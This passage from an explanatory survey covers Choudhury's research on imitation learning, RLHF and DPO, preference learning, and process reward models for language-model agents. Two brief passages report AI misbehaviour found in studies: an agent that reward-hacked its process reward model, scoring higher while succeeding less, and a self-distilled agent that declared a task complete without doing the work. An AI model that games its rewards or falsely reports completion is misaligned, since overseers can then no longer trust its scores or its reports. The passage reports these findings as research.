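In one household task, the student looks for two cellphones by opening one drawer after another. The teacher knows there is a phone on the desk but writes only that desks are a common place for phones, which is advice the student can use in a new house.

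The teacher in the main experiments was GPT-4o, and the students were smaller Llama models. The last column of the table shows GPT-4o's performance without the hidden information.

| Benchmark | Student | After demonstrations | Best with LEAP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 8 billion parameters | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, online shopping (score) | 8 billion | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
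| InterCode Bash, file tasks | 70 billion | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The students thus outperformed their teacher only when the teacher lacked its advantage. On InterCode, the margin was half a point, and an 8-billion-parameter student reached only 49.9%. Improvement was also uneven, with the three rounds of training on ALFWorld giving 91.0%, 83.6% and 91.8%.

A control experiment separated the effect of the hidden information from the effect of the corrections. A student trained on the privileged teacher's own successful demonstrations solved 42.5% of the ALFWorld tasks. It was quick when it succeeded, but the demonstrations included no recoveries from mistakes, and it often revisited the same places. The teacher's strength mattered less on ALFWorld than on WebShop. A Llama model taught by a privileged copy of itself also reached 91.8% on ALFWorld, but on WebShop self-teaching raised the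 score only to 39.8.

Choudhury and Sodhi then varied how freely the teacher could use the hidden information. They wrote five sets of instructions and ran one round of training with each. Success on ALFWorld was 73.1% with the least use of the information, 91.0% at the middle level and 5.2% at the highest. At the highest level, the teacher told the student to go straight to a certain stove burner because the kettle was there. The student could not know such things in a new game.

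Their theorem describes the same trade-off. After enough training, the student's average reward is at least

teacher's average reward − H × (ε + γ).

Here ε measures how far the teacher's choices are from the best a student could make with its own information, γ is the remaining training error, and H is again the reward lost to a mistake that the teacher then tries to correct. More hidden information raises the teacher's reward and can lower H, but it also raises ε. Choudhury and Sodhi prove that a best compromise exists if the teacher's choices must stay close to those it would make without the information. They could not impose this limit directly because they had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they relied on instructions in the prompt.

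### Later tests of privileged teachers

By 2026, many researchers were using a more direct method called on-policy self-distillation. The teacher is the same model as the student but has a hint or a solution in its prompt. The student attempts the task without that help, and training moves the student's probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) toward the teacher's.

Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, found that self-distillation can make agents worse than no training. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 12.3 points before training, 5.3 after self-distillation and 25.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A Gemma model fell from 13.0 to 0.6 with self-distillation. One trained agent had learned to act as confidently as a teacher that knew the answer. It queried the wrong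 part of a music app, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that did not exist.

Su and colleagues did get hints to help by using them another way. If the model mostly fails at a task, their method puts a hint in its prompt, lets it try again, and rewards success. The model never has to imitate a version of itself that knows more. In 78% of the successful attempts with hints, only one turn depended heavily on the hint, so the model could learn the other turns as general skills. The method raised the Qwen3 model's average to 27.4, slightly above ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain was larger for a smaller Qwen3 model, from 10.6 to 16.7.

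The damage also appears in mathematics. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that reason at length before answering. The average scores of all five on competition problems fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. For the smallest model, a larger teacher without the hidden solution raised accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, but the same teacher with the solution lowered it to 35.0%. Teachers that saw only the final answer did less harm than teachers that saw a full solution. The students had learned to write fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which they would otherwise use when reconsidering a step. When their answers had to be short, they did as well as before training or better.

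These results support LEAP's warning about teachers that rely too much on hidden information. They also cast doubt on the idea that a privileged copy of a model is generally a good teacher for it. Neither study refutes LEAP's self-teaching result, because LEAP's teacher rewrites whole steps and is instructed to conceal its privileged information. But Choudhury and Sodhi dismissed reinforcement learning as impractical for language-model agents and did not compare LEAP with it. In Su and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning was the stronger method by a wide margin.

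### Learning from human video

A video of a person also poses a problem because it contains no robot actions to copy. Choudhury's group first used language models to work around this. Huaxiaoyue Wang, a doctoral student in the group, led Demo2Code (2023), in which a language model summarizes demonstrations and then writes robot code for the task. MOSAIC (2024) combines several large pretrained models in a system of robots that cook with people. RHyME, which Kedia, Dan and colleagues introduced in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (2024), lets a robot follow a human video even when the person moves differently from the robot. It matches robot demonstrations with short human clips by comparing whole sequences of movement, so nobody has to record a person and a robot doing the same task.

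X-Sim, by Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), ignores the person's movements and copies what happens to the objects. If a person puts a cup on a shelf, the robot has to move the cup along a similar path, but it may hold the cup in its own way. The method has four stages:

1. A camera that also measures depth records the person. X-Sim builds a realistic simulation of the scene from the video and tracks the path of each object.
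2. A simulated robot learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for moving the objects as the person did.
3. The trained robot repeats the task in simulation under varied lighting and camera angles. A diffusion policy that sees only images learns from these runs.
4. When the real robot acts, X-Sim adjusts the policy's image processing so that real and simulated views of the same scene match.

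The third stage is a form of privileged distillation, because the first policy can use the simulator's exact object positions while the second has to rely on a camera. No one has to steer the real robot to collect demonstrations.

Dan and colleagues tested X-Sim on five manipulation tasks in two environments. It improved task progress by 30% on average over methods that track the person's hand or transfer a policy from simulation in other ways. It matched behavioral cloning from robot demonstrations with a tenth of the data-collection time, excluding the computing time for practice in simulation. The policies also worked from new camera positions. The approach depends on an accurate reconstruction of the scene, and a reward based on object paths can't specify how hard the robot may squeeze the cup.

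## Human preferences, reward models and language-model agents

People can often tell which of two summaries is better even if they could not write a perfect one themselves. Developers use such comparisons to fine-tune language models, and Choudhury and his co-authors have studied why one way of using them works better than another. He has also worked on a robot that asks people what they prefer, and on agents that learn from a score for each step they take.

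### Reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) usually has two stages. In the first, developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better and use their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The standard Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

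In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage.

**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) uses the language model's own probabilities as scores instead of training a separate reward model. An answer's score rises as it becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the scores are log 2 and −log 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 80% probability that the preferred answer is chosen. DPO is normally offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF is online because the policy trains on its own answers.

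### Why a reward model should not help

Online training has repeatedly beaten offline training in academic and industry studies, even though the extra stage of RLHF looks useless in theory. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some. The policy's new answers add no information about those preferences, since no person judges them.

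Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first proved that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions:

- The reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. A policy expresses a reward function by scoring each answer with the logarithm of its probability.
- Both methods find the exact optimum of their training objectives.
- There is no reference policy. Reinforcement learning instead includes a bonus for varied answers.

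Under these conditions, the reward function that best fits the comparisons is the log-probability of some policy. Direct training finds this policy. RLHF finds it too, because it scores highest under this reward function once the bonus for variety is included. The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few of the possible answers. A second theorem extends it to DPO with a reference policy, provided the network can represent the best policies for the objectives involved.

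The first condition is fairly realistic, because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer so that it outputs a single score.

### The summarization experiments

To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. They used DPO with the same settings for offline and online training, so that only the data differed. The offline version learned directly from human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those comparisons and had the policy write 25 summaries of each post. The summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO.

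Online training achieved a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when Choudhury and his coauthors used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of online training without any new human judgments also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO. They then examined five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| On-policy data is more useful in itself | The reward model that labels it learned from the old comparisons, so it adds no information about people's preferences |
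| Offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy | Both versions used the same penalty, and in earlier work an extra penalty did not fully close the gap |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Both versions used the same optimizer, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single policy |
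| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and this explanation gives no reason for that |

This evidence varies in strength. The case against on-policy data is mainly theoretical. The test with comparisons from a single policy gave mixed results, because online training that started from the original model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues confirmed that reward models perform better on unfamiliar answers, but still had to explain why.

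### How a simple judge narrows the search

Their own explanation starts from the **generation-verification gap**, which a task has when judging an answer is simpler than producing a good one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every point.

Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. The comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model but too few to determine a good policy directly. After the first stage, RLHF only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. Offline DPO searches every policy the network can represent, including many that fit the recorded comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward function. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if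 the networks can represent the solutions, offline training restricted to the smaller set of policies would give the same result as RLHF. But they know of no practical way to restrict the search this way except by training a reward model first.

DPO has the same problem even though it uses probabilities as scores. It builds up an answer's score token by token, and the right score for a token depends on how good the rest of the answer can be, so DPO is learning action values, which are about as hard to learn as the policy itself.

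Summaries seem fairly simple to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging one. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1% at most.
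- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows one written by a person. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary of every post, and a policy that knew it could simply write it out. Online training gave no improvement. More offline training did raise the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

The results of both tests were consistent with the explanation, but neither proves it. Two-word summaries may also leave any method less room to improve. The gap should disappear with enough comparisons, but it showed no sign of shrinking at the dataset sizes tested. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that the dataset was still too small. The main evidence also comes from one task and fairly small models, with a language model as the judge.

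### When preferences form a cycle

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can only describe preferences that form a consistent ranking. A group's preferences may not form one, even if each member's do. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d |
| 2 | c | d | a |
| 3 | d | a | c |

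Two of the three groups prefer a to c, two prefer c to d, and two prefer d to a. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would have to score a above c, c above d, and d above a. A reward model trained on such data may favor one option because of noise.

A **minimax winner** is a policy, possibly randomized, that no other policy beats in more than half of pairwise comparisons. In this example, the minimax winner picks each option a third of the time. Against a policy that always picks a, it wins half the comparisons when it also picks a (counting a tie as half a win), one third when it picks c, and two thirds when it picks d, so it wins half overall. The same is true against a policy that always picks c or one that always picks d. A policy that always picked a would lose two thirds of its comparisons with d.

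*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Gokul Swamy, Christoph Dann, Rahul Kidambi, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Alekh Agarwal, introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) to find minimax winners. Choudhury sometimes gets credit for this paper, but he is not an author. SPO is distinct from SPPO, another method from 2024.

The paper is still closely related to Choudhury's work. Swamy often writes papers with him, and their earlier work on moment matching also treated learning as a game. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, they and their co-authors called for research on pairwise preference models, which compare two answers directly and do not have to assume a consistent ranking.

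Finding a minimax winner normally takes two policies that compete to produce the preferred behavior. But the game is symmetric, since both policies choose from the same options and one's win is the other's loss. If they start out identical and use the same learning rule, they make the same changes in every round, so a single policy can play against itself instead. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of that policy's versions over all rounds approaches a minimax winner.

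In practice, SPO compares each new attempt at a task with the last 10 to 100 attempts and uses the share of wins as the reward. This shortcut does not work for language models because answers to different prompts are not comparable. Instead, the model has to write several answers to each prompt.

When three simulated groups had cyclic preferences over three options, SPO came very close to the minimax winner, while a policy trained with a reward model always settled on one option. On simulated control tasks where a hidden reward decided every comparison, SPO matched or outperformed the reward-model method. It also did better when the policy had to earn as much reward as possible early in an attempt but keep it below a limit in the last quarter. When some comparisons were randomly reversed, SPO was about as good as the reward-model method in some environments and noticeably worse in others,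 probably because it has no reward model to average out the noise. The experiments used computed preferences instead of human ones and did not include language models.

### A robot that asks questions

Choudhury's own work on preferences includes a robot that asks an individual what they want. A person who shows a robot where to put two apples in a refrigerator might want all fruit on that shelf, or only apples. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, used yes-or-no questions to settle such ambiguities:

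1. A language model proposes five preferences that are consistent with two demonstrations. APRICOT treats them as equally likely at first.
2. The language model writes two questions for each pair of preferences, or 20 in all. It also estimates how a user with each preference would answer.
3. APRICOT asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, then updates the probabilities.
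4. It stops when one plan is expected to do almost as well as the best plan for whichever preference is correct.

If the answers are certain, a question that separates two of the five preferences from the other three gives 0.97 bits of information, compared with 0.72 bits for a question that singles out one preference. The stopping rule also avoids needless questions. For example, if two preferences differ only in where the milk goes and there is no milk to put away, the robot doesn't have to ask which one applies.

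APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the user's in 58% of 100 test cases, asking an average of 2.15 questions. A method that asked no questions succeeded in 35%. Two methods in which a language model controlled the questioning succeeded in 39% and 43% and asked more questions than APRICOT. A language model played the user, so these tests do not show how well people would understand or answer the questions.

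Wang and colleagues also tested the planning system on a real robot in nine scenarios. In the most crowded refrigerators, it found collision-free places for 96% of the objects and satisfied the preference for 89%. These figures use the preference APRICOT inferred, which may have been wrong. The method also assumes that one of its five initial guesses is equivalent to the user's real preference.

### Scoring each step of an agent's work

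An agent that takes 30 steps and then fails gets little information about which step was wrong. A process reward model scores each step by how likely it is to lead to success. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, proposed two ways to train one. AgentPRM learns from the results of the agent's own attempts:

1. The agent attempts many tasks, several times each. For each action in each situation, AgentPRM averages the results of the attempts that included it. If six of ten succeeded, the action's target score is about 0.6.
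2. The process reward model learns to predict these scores.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the agent's scores while keeping it close to its previous policy. The process then starts again.

InversePRM is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns from an expert's demonstrations, without data on whether an attempt succeeded. Since a step's score estimates the total reward from that step onward, that score minus the next one estimates the reward for the step. InversePRM trains the model to make this difference large for the expert's steps and small for steps from all the agent's past policies. Reinforcement learning then works as in AgentPRM.

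Choudhury tested both on ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks he had used for LEAP, with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM | 64.9% | 73.9% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| InversePRM | 64.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% | not run |

AgentPRM overtook GPT-4o in the first round, and it reached 91.0% when the agent proposed 16 actions at each step and the process reward model picked one. InversePRM's expert, an agent trained with LEAP, also scored 91.0%, but ordinary supervised training on the expert's 10,000 demonstrations gave only 63.4%. The demonstrations mainly helped InversePRM learn faster than AgentPRM early on, and after two rounds the two were less than a point apart.

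AgentPRM's slow start was partly an exploration problem. The first round peaked at 82% when half of the situations used in reinforcement learning came from the expert, much as in the earlier work on expert resets. It peaked at 84% when the prompt temporarily included an instruction to try different strategies.

An agent can also learn to exploit errors in its reward model, which is called reward hacking. In one run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the process reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem with several reward models trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising too.

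In November 2025, Xi, Liao and colleagues introduced a different method, also called *AgentPRM*. They trained a process reward model to predict both the chance of success and how much each step changes it. They estimated these values from the differences between successive predictions, which requires fewer attempts than averaging results.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) provides further evidence for rewarding individual steps. An agent had to identify a secret number by asking questions, and its reward for each question depended mainly on the share of remaining candidates that the answer eliminated. This agent learned faster and found the number more often than one that received a single reward for the whole attempt. But this game allows an exact measure of progress, which most tasks do not.

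### Programs that one revision can fix

Writing code with the help of test results is a simpler problem than most multi-step tasks. However bad the earlier attempts were, the next one can still be a completely correct program. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, call this property one-step recoverability. Choudhury was one of two advisers on the project. In terms of the earlier bounds, the recoverability constant H is at most 1, so the imitation gap grows only linearly with the number of turns. Their method, μCode, repeats four steps:

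1. The model writes a program, runs it on public tests, and revises it using the results.
2. A verifier, which is a reward model for programs, learns to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program the model has written so far.
4. The model learns to write that program in every situation it reached while working on the problem.

This resembles DAgger, except that the verifier's choice replaces an expert's answer. It also removes the need to work out which earlier turn deserves credit for a later success.

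Using a 1-billion-parameter model, three turns, and a verifier that helped choose among five programs at each turn, μCode solved 50.7% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark and 41.7% of those in HumanEval. A method that trained only on the model's successful attempts solved 47.9% and 39.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, μCode solved 68.8% of MBPP and 62.2% of HumanEval, while the other method solved 68.6% and 63.2%. Jain and colleagues trained on only 374 problems, all in Python, and caution that the results may not apply to larger models.

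### Does online training help more on longer tasks?

If online training helps because judging is simpler than acting, its advantage should grow on tasks that require more planning. Swamy and colleagues made this prediction but did not test it. In Choudhury's ALFWorld experiments, InversePRM outperformed supervised training on the same demonstrations by 23 points, which is consistent with the prediction. But these results come from one benchmark and do not compare tasks of different lengths.

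In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues varied the number of turns an agent could take on four benchmarks. Agents trained with reinforcement learning had a large advantage over the original models when allowed many turns, but the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed when turns were few. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is indirect because the study compares training with no further training, rather than online with offline training, and because raising the turn limit does not make the task itself longer.

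The study also suggests a different reason for the advantage, namely that the trained models were better mainly at recovering from errors. When both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% in a grid world. After a deliberately inserted mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Learning to recover from errors is the traditional argument for letting a learner practice. Swamy and colleagues had doubted that this argument applies to a language model writing a single answer, since the model cannot take back what it has written. An agent can often correct a mistake on its next turn, so online training could help more on longer tasks even without a generation-verification gap.
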